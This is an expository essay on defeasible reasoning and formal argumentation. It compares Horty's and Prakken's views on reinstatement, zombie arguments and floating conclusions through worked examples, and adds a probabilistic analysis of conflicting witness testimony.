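In the last row, r₅ makes Jeff a new employee and r₂ makes him a Microsoft employee. Because he is new, r₄ makes him an abnormal Microsoft employee, so r₁ does not apply. Because he is in department X, r₇ makes him an abnormal new employee, so r₃ does not apply. Nothing makes him abnormal for department X, so r₆ applies. He has a million dollars in some of the remaining models and less in others, so we do not conclude that he is a millionaire.

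Ab₃ has no effect on Ab₁. Jeff is an unusual new employee, but he is still new, and a new employee is still an unusual employee. There is now an additional argument, E, that the company-wide default does not apply to Jeff because he is new. E also defeats A. C defeats B, but no argument defeats E, so A is not acceptable by Dung's definition and does not recover. The principle of reinstatement still holds, because A has an undefeated defeater.

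A critic may suspect that Prakken added r₄ only because he had seen the wrong answer and wanted another. Prakken himself warns against such tinkering and asks for general principles that determine when a default needs a clause. Pollock had supplied one for statistical defaults, which Prakken and Horty describe in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. Pollock treats "birds fly" as the premise "most birds fly", not as a rule of inference, and applies a general rule to it: if most Ps are Qs and x is a P, that is a defeasible reason to believe that x is a Q. Under a second rule, the general rule does not apply to x as a P if x is also an R, the Rs are a subclass of the Ps, and most Rs are not Qs. Pollock calls this a subproperty defeater. It is an undercutting defeater, because it removes a reason without supplying a contrary one.

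Most new Microsoft employees are not millionaires, so by Pollock's principle the company-wide figure is no reason to think that Jeff is one. No new fact about department X can undo this. The step to "the general rule does not apply" is deductive, so we could attack it only by denying a premise, and it remains true that Jeff is new and that most new employees are not millionaires. The principle yields r₄ and r₇ without anyone having to think about Jeff in particular. (It reflects the requirement in statistical reasoning that we use all the relevant evidence.)

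Prakken and Horty also discuss a version of the penguin example that depends on reinstatement. "Tweety can fly, because most birds can" and "Tweety cannot fly, because most penguins cannot" are equally strong, so they defeat each other. The subproperty defeater then defeats the argument from birds, and the argument from penguins recovers because no other argument attacks it. Without any form of reinstatement, Pollock's theory would not let us conclude that Tweety cannot fly. But Horty can accept this recovery because the attacker has lost all its force, much as in the blizzard example.

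### Cases where recovery looks right

If exception clauses always gave the same results as dropping direct reinstatement, dropping it would be simpler. So Prakken needs cases in which a directly defeated argument should recover, and he offers two.

One example concerns punishment for theft. Up to six years in prison is acceptable for theft in general. For theft out of poverty, more than three years is not acceptable. For theft during riots, only more than four years is acceptable. The riot rule takes priority over the poverty rule, which takes priority over the general rule. If someone steals out of poverty during a riot, Prakken thinks the sentence must be between four and six years, so the general rule counts again once the riot rule has defeated the poverty rule. He suggests this may be because considerations about the severity of punishment outweigh each other without switching each other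 off.

Suppose we had written an exception clause that switched off the general rule for anyone who steals out of poverty. The poor thief in the riot would then face a minimum of four years and no maximum, while a rich thief in the same riot would still have a six-year maximum. Poverty is supposed to count in the thief's favour, but the clause would make it a disadvantage.

The example is less like Microsoft than Prakken suggests, though. He describes both as cases in which the conclusion with the highest priority is logically weaker than the one with the lowest. "At least half a million" does follow from "at least a million", but "more than four years" does not follow from "at most six". The six-year limit also never conflicted with the rule about poverty, since any sentence of three years or less is also six years or less. The rule about poverty instead defeated the permission to impose,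 say, five years, and this permission later recovers. A critic could reply that the upper limit was never defeated, and that a better formalization would treat the limit and the permission separately.

Prakken's other case avoids this difficulty:

- John says that the suspect stabbed the victim.
- Bob says that the suspect did not kill the victim.
- Al says that the suspect killed the victim.

Bob is more credible than John, and Al is more credible than Bob. We may even suppose that Al is always right. If we take John to mean that the stabbing was fatal, the case has the same form as the Microsoft example. The weakest source makes the most specific claim, a stronger one contradicts it, and the strongest confirms only part of it. It still seems reasonable to believe John, because the only evidence against him was Bob's, and Bob was wrong.

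In Dung's theory, the status of an argument depends only on which arguments attack which. When formalized simply, the stories of Jeff and of the three witnesses have the same structure of three arguments and two defeats, so no theory of that kind can accept John's claim and reject the claim that Jeff is a millionaire. The stories differ in how the winning argument affects the middle one. If Al is right, Bob's statement is false and so is no evidence against John. But even if people in department X have at least half a million, it is still true that most new employees have less, and this is still a reason not to apply the company-wide figure to Jeff.

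In the case of the witnesses, recovery only gives John's testimony back the weight it had before Bob spoke. If we would not have believed John on his word alone, we should not believe him about the stabbing now. Recovery also depends on why we reject Bob's testimony. Horty's slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, prepared some years after the dispute, describe three mathematicians of increasing reliability. The first says he has proved a conjecture, the second says she has proved its negation, and the third says the second is too unreliable to trust. The first is even less reliable than the second, so we should not believe the conjecture. Al contradicts Bob on one point, which is compatible with thinking that Bob and John are generally honest. If Al had said instead that nobody as unreliable as Bob deserves belief, we should not accept John's testimony either.

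Horty compares the mathematicians with three army officers. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The structure and priorities are the same, but here the soldier should obey the captain, although the captain ranks below the major. In Horty's formalism the lowest-ranking default recovers in both cases, so for the mathematicians he adds a statement that excluding a default also excludes every weaker one. Prakken likewise recommends letting the logic allow recovery and adding a premise where the subject requires something else.

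### Discarding arguments early

Horty had a further complaint about Dung's theory and the systems like it. They first collect all the arguments and all the defeats, and only then work out which arguments are justified. He preferred to evaluate arguments while constructing them, one step at a time, and to discard an argument as soon as it was clearly indefensible, so that it could not affect anything else. His example is Larry, who is a public defender and rents a home in Brentwood, an expensive part of Los Angeles:

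- A: Larry is rich, because public defenders are lawyers and lawyers are rich.
- B: Larry is not rich, because public defenders are not rich.
- C: Larry is rich, because people who live in Brentwood are rich.
- D: Larry is not rich, because people who rent in Brentwood are not rich.

B defeats A and D defeats C by specificity, and A and C do not defeat them in return. There is no ground for ranking public defenders against Brentwood residents, or lawyers against Brentwood tenants, so B and C defeat each other, and so do A and D. Every argument therefore has a defeater, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. There are two stable extensions, {B, D} and {A, C}. In {A, C} each argument defends the other, since C defeats B, the more specific argument against A, and A defeats D, the more specific argument against C. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Larry's wealth.

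This looks too cautious. Both reasons for thinking Larry rich come from broad groups, and for each we have better information about a narrower group he belongs to. Under Horty's procedure, we discard A as soon as we see B, and C as soon as we see D. Nothing then opposes B and D, so we conclude that Larry is not rich.

Prakken replies that the example is not really about when to evaluate arguments. Once we have constructed A and B, A is clearly indefensible only if we regard it as irrelevant that C defeats B. Someone who accepts direct reinstatement can evaluate step by step and still refuse to discard A at that point. In his view Larry is therefore another example against reinstatement, and he treats it in the same way as Jeff. He adds a rule that a public defender is an abnormal lawyer as regards wealth, and another that a Brentwood tenant is an abnormal Brentwood resident. These produce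 two undefeated arguments, E and F, which undercut A and C respectively. E and F enter the grounded extension first. B then enters because F defeats its only defeater, C, and D enters because E defeats A. The reasoner concludes by reinstatement that Larry is not rich, since B and D both had defeaters and recovered.

### Zombie arguments

Discarding arguments early can also let through a conclusion that ought to stay open. Prakken illustrates this with Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago:

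- A⁻: Dixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker.
- B: Dixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican.
- A: Dixon is a pacifist (by A⁻), so he has no gun.
- C: Dixon has a gun, because he lives in Chicago.

The defaults about Quakers and Republicans are equally strong, as in the Nixon example. The default that pacifists have no guns takes priority over the default about people in Chicago, so A defeats C.

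In Horty's procedure, A⁻ and B conflict and neither wins, so we discard both. We never construct A, because A⁻ is its first half. C then has no opponent, and we conclude that Dixon has a gun. But we don't know whether Dixon is a pacifist, and if he is, he probably has no gun, so we should be unsure about the gun too. We get that result if we consider both ways of resolving the conflict. In one stable extension Dixon is a pacifist without a gun, and in the other he is not a pacifist and has one. The grounded extension is empty, so it doesn't support a conclusion about the gun either.

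David Makinson and Karl Schlechta had described the problem in 1991 and called arguments like A zombies. A is not alive, because nobody is entitled to accept its conclusion, but it is not quite dead, because it can still stop us from accepting C. Horty knew of zombies at the time. In *A Skeptic's Menagerie*, published the same year, he, Touretzky and Thomason examined both zombies and reinstatement, and reported that subtle differences in how a system constructs arguments can profoundly affect its conclusions and its efficiency. So there are practical reasons to discard arguments early. Prakken objects that Horty's method is meant to be the more skeptical one, yet in Dixon's case it accepts a conclusion that less skeptical methods leave undecided. He calls this self-defeating.

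The objection does not depend on accepting floating conclusions, which are conclusions that every extension supports but through different arguments. The grounded extension never includes them and still gives the correct result for Dixon.

Pollock made a similar mistake in his 1987 theory, which disregarded all arguments that defeat themselves. Suppose a witness says that he is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim. The argument that he is not credible relies on his own word, so it defeats itself. Under the 1987 theory, nothing then counts against the rest of his testimony, and a reasoner would accept that the suspect hit the victim. In Pollock's revised theory of 1994 and 1995, the argument that the witness is not credible is still not justified, but it can block his other testimony. Prakken and Horty call this result desirable. So by the time he wrote that paper, Horty had endorsed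 at least one argument that is not justified but can still block others.

Prakken accepts one case in which a zombie has no effect. One spy, Al, reports that the enemy has retreated to the mountains, and another, Bob, reports that it has retreated to the forest. The mountains are safe by default, but not if the enemy is there. Prakken adds a principle that two sources who contradict each other both lose their credibility, so neither report is a reason to believe anything. We then cannot construct an argument that the mountains are dangerous, so we conclude that they are safe. He thinks this is reasonable when we have no ground for preferring either spy, because the conflict is about the credibility of sources, while the conflict in the Dixon case is between two empirical regularities.

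Prakken's principle is hard to accept here because it treats a weakened report as no report at all. A commander who hears from one spy that the enemy is in the mountains, and from an equally good spy that it is in the forest, knows more than a commander who has heard nothing. Each report may be too weak to believe, yet strong enough that we should not rely on the default that the mountains are safe. The principle creates the same problem for Al's argument that early discarding created for the argument about Dixon's pacifism. A rule that a contested report of danger still blocks the presumption of safety could repair this, but it would be one more thing to write into the example by hand.

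### The logic or the representation

Everyone in this dispute rejects the conclusion that Jeff is a millionaire. They also agree that we can't combine direct reinstatement with plain defaults and a preference for more specific defaults. Horty blamed direct reinstatement, and Prakken blamed the plain defaults.

Prakken also argued for keeping direct reinstatement because all the methods he considered that treat zombies correctly, such as the grounded extension, accept it. Rejecting the principle therefore seemed hard to do without running into trouble with cases like Dixon. The default logic in Horty's later slides shows that this is possible. In that logic, a default is triggered when its premise holds and nothing has excluded it. A triggered default defeats any lower-ranking default with a contrary conclusion, even if a third default defeats it in turn. The default about new employees therefore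 permanently defeats the company-wide default, even though the default about department X defeats the one about new employees. But when defaults of equal strength conflict, as with Dixon's pacifism, the logic keeps both possibilities in separate extensions. The table compares what a skeptical reasoner concludes in each logic if we write the defaults in their simple form.

| Example | With direct reinstatement | With Horty's later definition |
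|---|---|---|
| Jeff | at least $1 million | at least $½ million |
| Larry | undecided | not rich |
| Dixon | undecided whether he has a gun | undecided whether he has a gun |
| Three witnesses | the suspect stabbed the victim | the suspect killed the victim, perhaps by other means |

Horty's definition gives the better answer for Jeff and Larry, but direct reinstatement gives the better answer for the witnesses. Horty's logic can also give the better answer for the witnesses, but only if we add that Al's word excludes Bob's testimony, as the colonel's order excludes the major's. In another of Horty's examples, an object looks red to someone who has taken both a drug that makes everything look red and its antidote. The drug excludes the inference from looking red to being red, the antidote excludes that exclusion, and the inference recovers.

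So both logics can express the difference between Jeff and John, but only if something is added to the plain defaults. Prakken has to add that a default stays blocked, and Horty has to add that one recovers. This supports Prakken's main claim, that the language needs a way to control which defaults block which. It does not show that a blocked default should recover when nothing has been added.

One way to choose is to ask which omission does more harm. If we use direct reinstatement and forget an exception clause, we believe that Jeff is a millionaire. If we use Horty's definition and forget to exclude Bob's testimony, we only lack an opinion about how the victim died, and a skeptical reasoner would normally prefer a missing opinion to an unsupported one. But leaving John's argument defeated can also produce an unsupported opinion. Suppose that people normally do not carry knives, and that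 John's testimony is the only evidence that the suspect was carrying one. While John's argument stays defeated, nothing opposes the presumption about knives, so in Horty's logic we conclude that the suspect was not carrying one.

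## Should we accept a conclusion that conflicting arguments share?

Two equally strong arguments can defeat each other when no third argument defeats either. A skeptical reasoner then accepts neither, but both may lead to the same conclusion. The standard example, from the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, is a variant of the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally doves and Republicans are normally hawks. Doves think that military force is never appropriate, and hawks think that it is appropriate after the slightest provocation, so nobody is both, and anyone who is either is politically extreme. One argument is that Nixon was a Quaker, so he was a dove, so he was extreme. The other is that he was a Republican, so he was a hawk, so he was extreme. Should we conclude that Nixon was extreme if we can't say whether he was a hawk or a dove?

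"Nixon was extreme" is a floating conclusion because every extension supports it, but by different arguments. Makinson and Schlechta chose the name because such a conclusion floats above the conflicting arguments for it.

### Shared arguments and shared conclusions

Ginsberg's example has two extensions. The table lists what each contains besides the facts that Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican.

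| Extension | Arguments | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₁ | Quaker, so dove; Quaker, so dove, so not a hawk; Quaker, so dove, so extreme | dove, not a hawk, extreme |
| Φ₂ | Republican, so hawk; Republican, so hawk, so not a dove; Republican, so hawk, so extreme | hawk, not a dove, extreme |

C(Φ) is the set of conclusions that the arguments in Φ support. A skeptic who accepts only the arguments that both extensions contain gets C(Φ₁ ∩ Φ₂), which consists of the two facts. A skeptic who accepts every conclusion that both extensions support gets C(Φ₁) ∩ C(Φ₂), which also includes "Nixon was politically extreme". In the original diamond, these policies give the same result because the extensions there share no conclusions beyond the facts.

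Ginsberg first raised the example in 1987, from the audience after a conference talk on a theory by Horty, Thomason and Touretzky. That theory built a single set of acceptable arguments. Lynn Stein later stated the objection as a dilemma. If the set includes one of the arguments about Nixon, the choice is arbitrary, and if it includes neither, the theory misses a conclusion that a skeptic ought to draw.

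Default logic yields floating conclusions when a skeptic intersects its extensions, and so do logics of preferred models, because neither records the arguments. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) calls logics that intersect extensions indirectly skeptical. Directly skeptical logics, which build one set of conclusions without using extensions, never yield floating conclusions, and neither does Horty's procedure of discarding defeated arguments early.

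Pollock considers every way of resolving a conflict in his 1995 theory. He noticed, crediting Makinson and Schlechta, that a conclusion could be undefeated under every resolution even though each argument for it was defeated under at least one. He refused to accept such conclusions because he held that a conclusion is undefeated only if some undefeated argument supports it. Most writers took the opposite view, and Prakken reports that people generally consider it a drawback if a logic misses these "floating conclusions".

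### An inheritance and a yacht

Horty's main example against the majority view is about a man whose parents have half a million dollars each. Both have a disease that will certainly kill them within a month. The man wants to buy a yacht, and to reserve it he must pay a large deposit now and the balance in six weeks. He can pay the balance only if he inherits at least half a million dollars by then, and if he can't pay it he loses the deposit. So he should pay the deposit if he believes he will inherit that much, and otherwise he should not.

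He writes to his brother and sister, who have both talked with their parents about the wills. Neither sibling has ever been known to make a mistake or deceive anyone. The brother replies that Father is leaving his money to the brother but Mother is leaving hers to the buyer. The sister replies that Mother is leaving her money to the sister but Father is leaving his to the buyer. Each adds, "so you're in good shape". The buyer can't find out more, because the wills are sealed, the parents are in a coma, and his brother and sister have gone trekking in the Andes.

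Let F mean "the buyer inherits from Father" and M mean "the buyer inherits from Mother". The brother asserts ¬F ∧ M and the sister asserts F ∧ ¬M. There are two extensions, one for each sibling's letter, and both contain "F or M". If the buyer accepts shared conclusions, he pays the deposit. If he accepts only shared arguments, he doesn't pay it, because no argument that he will inherit appears in both extensions.

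Horty would not pay, and says that most people he has told about the example also distrust the conclusion. At least one of the letters must be wrong, so it is easy to imagine that both are. Father may be leaving his money to the brother and Mother hers to the sister, in which case each sibling is right about their own inheritance and wrong only about the buyer's.

To meet the objection that nobody should risk a large deposit on a relative's word, Horty supposes that only the brother has written. By hypothesis, the brother is as reliable as our own eyes, or as a bank officer who tells us that money has reached our account. We could hardly manage without trusting such sources, so the buyer may believe him and pay the deposit. If the sister's letter then gives the buyer any reason to be less confident that he will inherit, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by an unopposed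 argument. A skeptic could then coherently accept conclusions supported by unopposed arguments and decline floating ones. This is all Horty needs, but it depends on the letter lowering the buyer's confidence.

Another objection is that the letters contain four claims, not two. Suppose we write a separate default for each claim: that Father is not leaving his money to the buyer, that Mother is, and so on. There are then four extensions, in which the buyer inherits from both parents, only from Father, only from Mother, or from neither. "F or M" is missing from the last, so it is no longer a skeptical conclusion. This version has some merit, since each of the four outcomes makes exactly two of the four claims false, and counting false claims therefore gives no reason to ignore the outcome in which the buyer gets nothing. Horty nevertheless calls the method "wishful formalization". He thinks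 that the premises should be as close as possible to what people said, and that if we rewrite them to get the answer we want, we are doing reasoning that the logic is supposed to do.

### Spies, economists and commuters

Horty's version of the spies example is harder to dismiss because it explains how both spies could be wrong. A commander has orders to press ahead, but an attack would be suicidal if the enemy's main force is still in place. One spy reports that the main column has left through the mountains and that the enemy sent a small group along the river as a diversion. The other reports that the main column left along the river and the diversion went through the mountains. Both conclude that only a small force remains. But the enemy may have sent a diversion each way, fooled both spies, and kept its main force in place to meet the attack.

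In another case, the economy is growing strongly with low inflation, and forecasters are evenly divided. Half of them use a model that has been reliable in the past, and predict that growth will raise inflation and cause a downturn. The other half have adjusted a few parameters in the same model, and predict that inflation will fall until deflation causes a downturn. Horty would not sell his shares because of these forecasts, since the two forces may cancel out and leave the economy healthy. An investor might also hesitate because both groups depend on one model, and if it no longer fits the economy, neither forecast is reliable.

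Horty is surprised that so many people find Ginsberg's example persuasive. If he heard of someone other than Nixon who was both a Quaker and a Republican, he would not know what to expect. The two influences might pull the person to one extreme, but they might just as well produce a moderate who thinks force is sometimes justified after serious provocation.

Reiter's 1980 paper on default logic contains a similar case, in which Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto. People tend to live in the city where they work and in the city where their spouse lives. These defaults give two extensions, and the floating conclusion is that Mary lives in Toronto or Vancouver. Horty would accept this conclusion, but he compares Mary with Carol, who works in College Park, Maryland, and whose spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. By the same defaults, Carol lives in College Park or Alexandria.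 She may well live in Washington, though, which is between the two and an easy commute from both. Horty concludes that we accept the inference about Mary because we know that Toronto and Vancouver are far apart, and that it should not follow from the defaults by logic alone.

### Must one of the extensions be right?

Floating conclusions look like a familiar deductive inference. If B implies A, C implies A, and either B or C is true, then A is true. The corresponding argument about extensions is that two extensions both support A and one of them is right, so A is true. Horty points out that we aren't given the last premise. Each extension is the position of a possible credulous reasoner, who has settled every conflict one way or another. He asks why a skeptic, who follows a different policy, should assume that one of the credulous reasoners is right. Sometimes the assumption is reasonable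 and the skeptic just doesn't know which one is right. In other cases the arguments weaken each other so much that all the credulous reasoners could be wrong.

In simple examples, we can show that whether to accept the floating conclusions depends entirely on this assumption. Suppose one extension consists of everything that follows from the facts and B, and the other of everything that follows from the facts and C. A sentence follows from the facts and "B or C" exactly when it follows both from the facts and B and from the facts and C. The extensions therefore share exactly the consequences of the facts and "B or C", so accepting all the floating conclusions amounts to accepting "B or C". But "B or C" is itself a floating conclusion, like "Mary lives in Toronto or Vancouver", so we can't use it as an independent reason to accept the others.

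A defender might reply that things are most normal when "B or C" is true. In the yacht story, the buyer inherits from just one parent if one letter is mistaken, and inherits nothing if two are. McCarthy's method of circumscription uses this comparison, since it prefers models with as few abnormalities as possible. Each of its preferred models contains one mistaken sibling, and "F or M" is true in all of them.

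This is a good reason if the siblings make mistakes independently. It is much weaker if whatever misled one of them probably misled the other too, because two mistakes are then hardly less likely than one. The comparison also doesn't fit Carol's case. If she lives in Washington, she breaks both defaults, so counting abnormalities makes Washington less normal than College Park or Alexandria. Yet Washington is attractive because it partly satisfies both reasons behind the defaults, to be near her work and to live with her spouse.

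### A case for acceptance, and rules for refusal

Prakken's example of a good floating conclusion is about Brygt Rykkje, who was born in Holland and has a Norwegian name. His birthplace is a reason to think he is Dutch, and his name is a reason to think he is Norwegian. Both the Dutch and Norwegians normally like ice skating, so he probably does too. Nobody has objected to this conclusion. Horty accepts it in his later slides, and lists as an open question how to distinguish cases like this from those where we don't want the floating conclusion.

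Prakken considers the conclusion about Rykkje safe because the defaults are statistical regularities. Their conflict over one man does not suggest that either sample was unfair, so both keep their force. He likewise expects a judge to accept a conclusion that two conflicting interpretations of a legal norm share. If the defendant has committed a tort under both, the judge need not choose between them. The possibilities between "Dutch" and "Norwegian" also support the conclusion about Rykkje. If he held two passports, or had grown up in a Norwegian family in Amsterdam and thought of himself as a bit of each, he would still probably like skating. In Carol's case, the possibility between College Park and Alexandria is Washington, which does not support the shared conclusion.

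When a floating conclusion seems wrong, Prakken suspects that we have read an unstated default into the story. In the yacht case, which he retells with an investment instead of a yacht, we may be assuming that people tell the truth about their intentions, and that we can't rely on this once we find that somebody has told different people different things. If we write down both assumptions, there are also extensions in which neither parent leaves the buyer anything, so the conclusion no longer floats. In Carol's case, the missing default is that couples who work in different cities tend to live somewhere between them.

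That default implies that Mary lives somewhere around Manitoba if her spouse works in Toronto. We would need to add that the cities must be within commuting distance, and Horty thought the inference depended on that knowledge of geography. So the two of them agree about what matters, but differ about whether to write it into the premises or treat it as an objection to the pattern of inference.

Prakken admits that it is harder to find a suppressed assumption in the story of the spies. Here he relies on his rule that sources who contradict each other both lose their credibility, which he writes in Pollock's system as follows:

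- If a witness says p, that is a defeasible reason to believe p.
- If another witness says q, and p and q can't both be true, that is a defeasible reason not to count the testimony that p as support for p.

Suppose John says the suspect stabbed the victim and Bob says the suspect shot the victim. Nobody disputes that they said these things, so each statement undercuts the argument based on the other. This leaves one extension, which contains no argument that the suspect killed the victim. The rule that conflicting testimonies undercut each other is defeasible, so special reasons to trust one of the witnesses can defeat it.

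The rule is too strong, however. Suppose two pedestrians both say that a red car ran a light and hit a cyclist, but one says the number plate ended in 7 and the other says it ended in 1. Their statements can't both be true, so by the rule neither gives us any reason to believe that a red car hit the cyclist. Most people would still believe it and assume that somebody misread a digit. We could repair this by dividing each statement into parts and applying the rule only to the digits. But if we divide John's and Bob's statements in the same way, the rule applies only to the weapon, and we conclude that the suspect killed the victim, which Prakken wanted to avoid. Neither way of representing the testimony gives the right answer in both cases, so something else must explain the difference between them.

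### Ten cases and five explanations

Two decades later, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, collected ten cases, some from the literature and some new. They sorted the cases by whether the conclusion seemed acceptable to themselves and to people they had asked, mostly academics. They did not run a formal study.

| Conflicting claims | Shared conclusion | Verdict |
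|---|---|---|
| Rykkje is Dutch, or Norwegian | He likes ice skating | accept |
| Susan wants to study in Amsterdam, or in Utrecht | She will have trouble finding housing | accept |
| A cup is red (says Anna), or yellow (says Ben) | Its colour has a longer wavelength than blue | accept |
| Mary lives in Toronto, or in Vancouver | She lives in one of these two cities | accept |
| A cup is red (says Anna), or yellow (says Ben) | It has a primary colour | reject |
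| Carol lives in College Park, or in Alexandria | She lives in one of these two cities | reject |
| Nixon is a hawk, or a dove | He is politically extreme | reject |
| There will be inflation, or deflation | There will be a downturn | reject |
| The buyer will inherit from Mother, or from Father | He can afford the yacht | reject |
| Peter killed the victim with a knife, or with a gun | Peter killed the victim | reject |

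The verdict on Nixon was the most controversial, and some people changed their minds after hearing the reasons for rejecting the conclusion. Schuster and colleagues then tested five explanations against the table.

One explanation is vagueness. There is no sharp line between red and yellow, so Anna and Ben may be looking at an orange cup. Orange light has a longer wavelength than blue light, but orange is not a primary colour, which explains the different verdicts on the cup. But the yacht and Rykkje cases don't involve a vague concept, so vagueness can't explain why we reject one conclusion and accept the other.

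Broersen had suggested in an unpublished manuscript that we should accept a shared conclusion when the conflicting arguments rest on desires, but not when they rest on beliefs. A belief is meant to fit the world, so when two beliefs conflict, each casts doubt on the other. Conflicting desires need not do this. Susan wants to study in Amsterdam because her boyfriend studies there, and in Utrecht because her best friend does. She can't do both, but at least one of the desires will survive, and housing is hard to find in both cities, so she will have trouble finding it either way. Rykkje's case refutes the suggestion, because it contains only beliefs and we accept the conclusion. The suggestion also fails for desires. If Carol's story were about where she would like to live, we would have to accept that she will live in College Park or Alexandria, and this is no more convincing than before.

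The third explanation is Prakken's own proposal about hidden defaults, and the paper he co-wrote criticizes it quite strongly. The proposal gives the right result in the yacht, murder and Nixon cases if we add suitable defaults. But Mary's case and Carol's have the same explicit defaults, so we still need to know why one has a hidden default and the other does not.

The remaining two explanations do better. One is that we should reject a floating conclusion if it does not follow from a plausible compromise between the conflicting claims. By "compromise" Schuster and colleagues mean a possibility between the two claims that we can't ignore. Washington is a compromise between College Park and Alexandria, orange between red and yellow, moderate politics between hawk and dove, and stable prices between inflation and deflation. Mary's case has no such city. But this doesn't explain the yacht or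 the murder, since nobody rejects the witnesses' shared conclusion on the grounds that the weapon might have been something between a knife and a gun.

The other explanation is that some conflicts cast doubt on more than the conflicting claims. When two witnesses disagree about the weapon, we wonder whether they saw the killing at all, or whether they agreed beforehand to accuse Peter. By contrast, Rykkje's birth in Holland doesn't make his name any less Norwegian. But this explanation can't distinguish Mary from Carol, or the two conclusions about the cup, because the conflict is of the same kind in each pair.

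Schuster and colleagues therefore combine the last two. They say we should accept a floating conclusion by default, and reject it if there is a plausible compromise from which it doesn't follow, or if the conflict discredits the sources. In all ten cases the conflicting claims are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. Each reason for rejection is a way that both claims may turn out false, and Schuster and colleagues expect people to find others.

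This proposal explains the table well, as it was designed to. But six of the ten cases are exceptions, which is odd for a default, although the cases weren't chosen to be representative. The cup example also shows how much depends on how we explain a disagreement. According to Schuster and colleagues, we go on trusting Anna and Ben because they have no reason to lie about a cup. But if one person sees red and another sees yellow, the lighting may be strange, and then the cup could be white or even blue. If we suspect the lighting, the conclusion about wavelength is no safer than the conclusion about Peter.

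Knowing that one of two conflicting claims must be true does not settle what we may do. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom the police stop in his car with stolen jewellery, which he says he bought. Buying stolen goods is a crime in both Germany and the Netherlands, so he is guilty of either theft or buying stolen goods. By their account, a German court may convict him of whichever crime carries the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court may not convict him unless the evidence shows which one he committed.

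### Independent mistakes and shared ones

The condition that a conflict "discredits the sources" is hard to apply without knowing when it does so. Probabilities can help. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that exactly one of three things is true: the suspect stabbed the victim (probability 0.3), shot the victim (0.3), or did not kill the victim (0.4). Before anyone testifies, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 0.6. One witness then says the suspect stabbed the victim, and another says the suspect shot the victim.

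Assume to begin with that the witnesses make their mistakes independently. Each tells the truth with a probability of 0.9, and gives each of the two wrong answers with a probability of 0.05. For each possibility, we multiply its initial probability by the chance that the witnesses would say what they said. After the first witness the results are:

- stabbed: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- shot: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
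- did not kill: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

The probability of guilt is (0.27 + 0.015) / 0.305, or 93%. After both witnesses the results are:

- stabbed: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0135
- shot: 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0135
- did not kill: 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.001

The probability of guilt is now 0.027 / 0.028, or 96%. It has gone up even though the second witness contradicted the first, because only one witness is mistaken if the suspect is guilty, but both are if the suspect is innocent. A reasoner who accepts statements with a probability above 95% would not accept that the suspect is guilty after hearing one witness, but would after hearing a second who disagreed about the weapon.

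Now assume that the witnesses can go wrong together. There is a 0.2 chance that both are guessing, perhaps because the street was too dark, and each picks one of the three answers at random. Otherwise each is right with probability 0.99 and gives each wrong answer with probability 0.005. If the suspect stabbed the victim, the chance that the first witness says "stabbed" is 0.2 × ⅓ + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.859. If not, it is 0.2 × ⅓ + 0.8 × 0.005, or about 0.071. With these figures, the probability of guilt after the first witness is 91%.

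For both statements together, the chances are:

- if the suspect stabbed the victim: 0.2 × 1/9 + 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0262
- if the suspect shot the victim: the same
- if the suspect did not kill the victim: 0.2 × 1/9 + 0.8 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0222

Multiplying by the initial probabilities gives about 0.0157 for guilt and 0.0089 for innocence, so the probability of guilt is 64%.

| | Independent mistakes | Possible shared failure |
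|---|---|---|
| Before any testimony | 60% | 60% |
| After "stabbed" | 93% | 91% |
| After "stabbed" and "shot" | 96% | 64% |

The second witness lowers the probability of guilt because witnesses who are not guessing are right 99% of the time, so two of them hardly ever disagree. When two witnesses do disagree, it is about 90% probable that both were guessing, and guesses are not evidence about the suspect. If witnesses who were not guessing were right only 90% of the time, ordinary error could explain the disagreement more easily, and the second witness would lower the probability of guilt only from 86% to 78%.

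This may be why the yacht case is so effective. Horty makes the brother and sister as reliable as anyone could be so that we won't object that the buyer shouldn't trust them. But the more reliable they are, the more their disagreement suggests a common source of error, such as the parents misleading everyone about the wills. So the buyer's confidence can reasonably fall when the second letter arrives, as Horty needs it to. But if the siblings could only have made separate mistakes, it should rise.

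Both versions of the murder case have the same default, that what a witness says is normally true, and the same two extensions. If we accept floating conclusions, we find the suspect guilty in both, which is reasonable when the probability of guilt is 96% but not when it is 64%. If we use Prakken's rule that contradictory witnesses undercut each other, we ignore both statements and return to 60%, which is about right if the witnesses may have been wrong for the same reason but far too low if their mistakes are independent. To choose between these approaches, we need information that is in neither the default nor the statements, such as whether the witnesses were standing in the same dark street.

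## What does a counterexample to a defeasible pattern show?

When a pattern of defeasible reasoning leads to a bad conclusion, Horty treats the case as evidence against the pattern, while Prakken looks for something missing from the description of the case. In deductive logic, Prakken's response would usually not be a good defense of the pattern.

### Why one case refutes a deductive form

Someone might argue that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. This argument has the form "if A, then B; B; so A". We refute the form by describing a dry day on which a cleaning lorry has just hosed the street, because both premises are then true and the conclusion is false.

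A critic of the form can add any amount of detail to the story, including a lorry that the premises don't mention. Deductive logic is monotonic, so if the conclusion followed deductively from the premises, it would also follow from the premises together with a report about the lorry. It doesn't follow from the longer list, so it doesn't follow from the premises alone. In symbols, the contrapositive of monotonicity is that if Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊬ φ, then Σ ⊬ φ.

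A critic can't reject a defeasible pattern just because its conclusion no longer follows when information is added to the premises. "Tweety flies" does not follow from "Tweety is a bird and a penguin", but that is no objection to concluding it from "Tweety is a bird". A counterexample detailed enough to be convincing may also contain information that defeats the inference, and Prakken therefore says that the boundary between a counterexample and such information "becomes vague".

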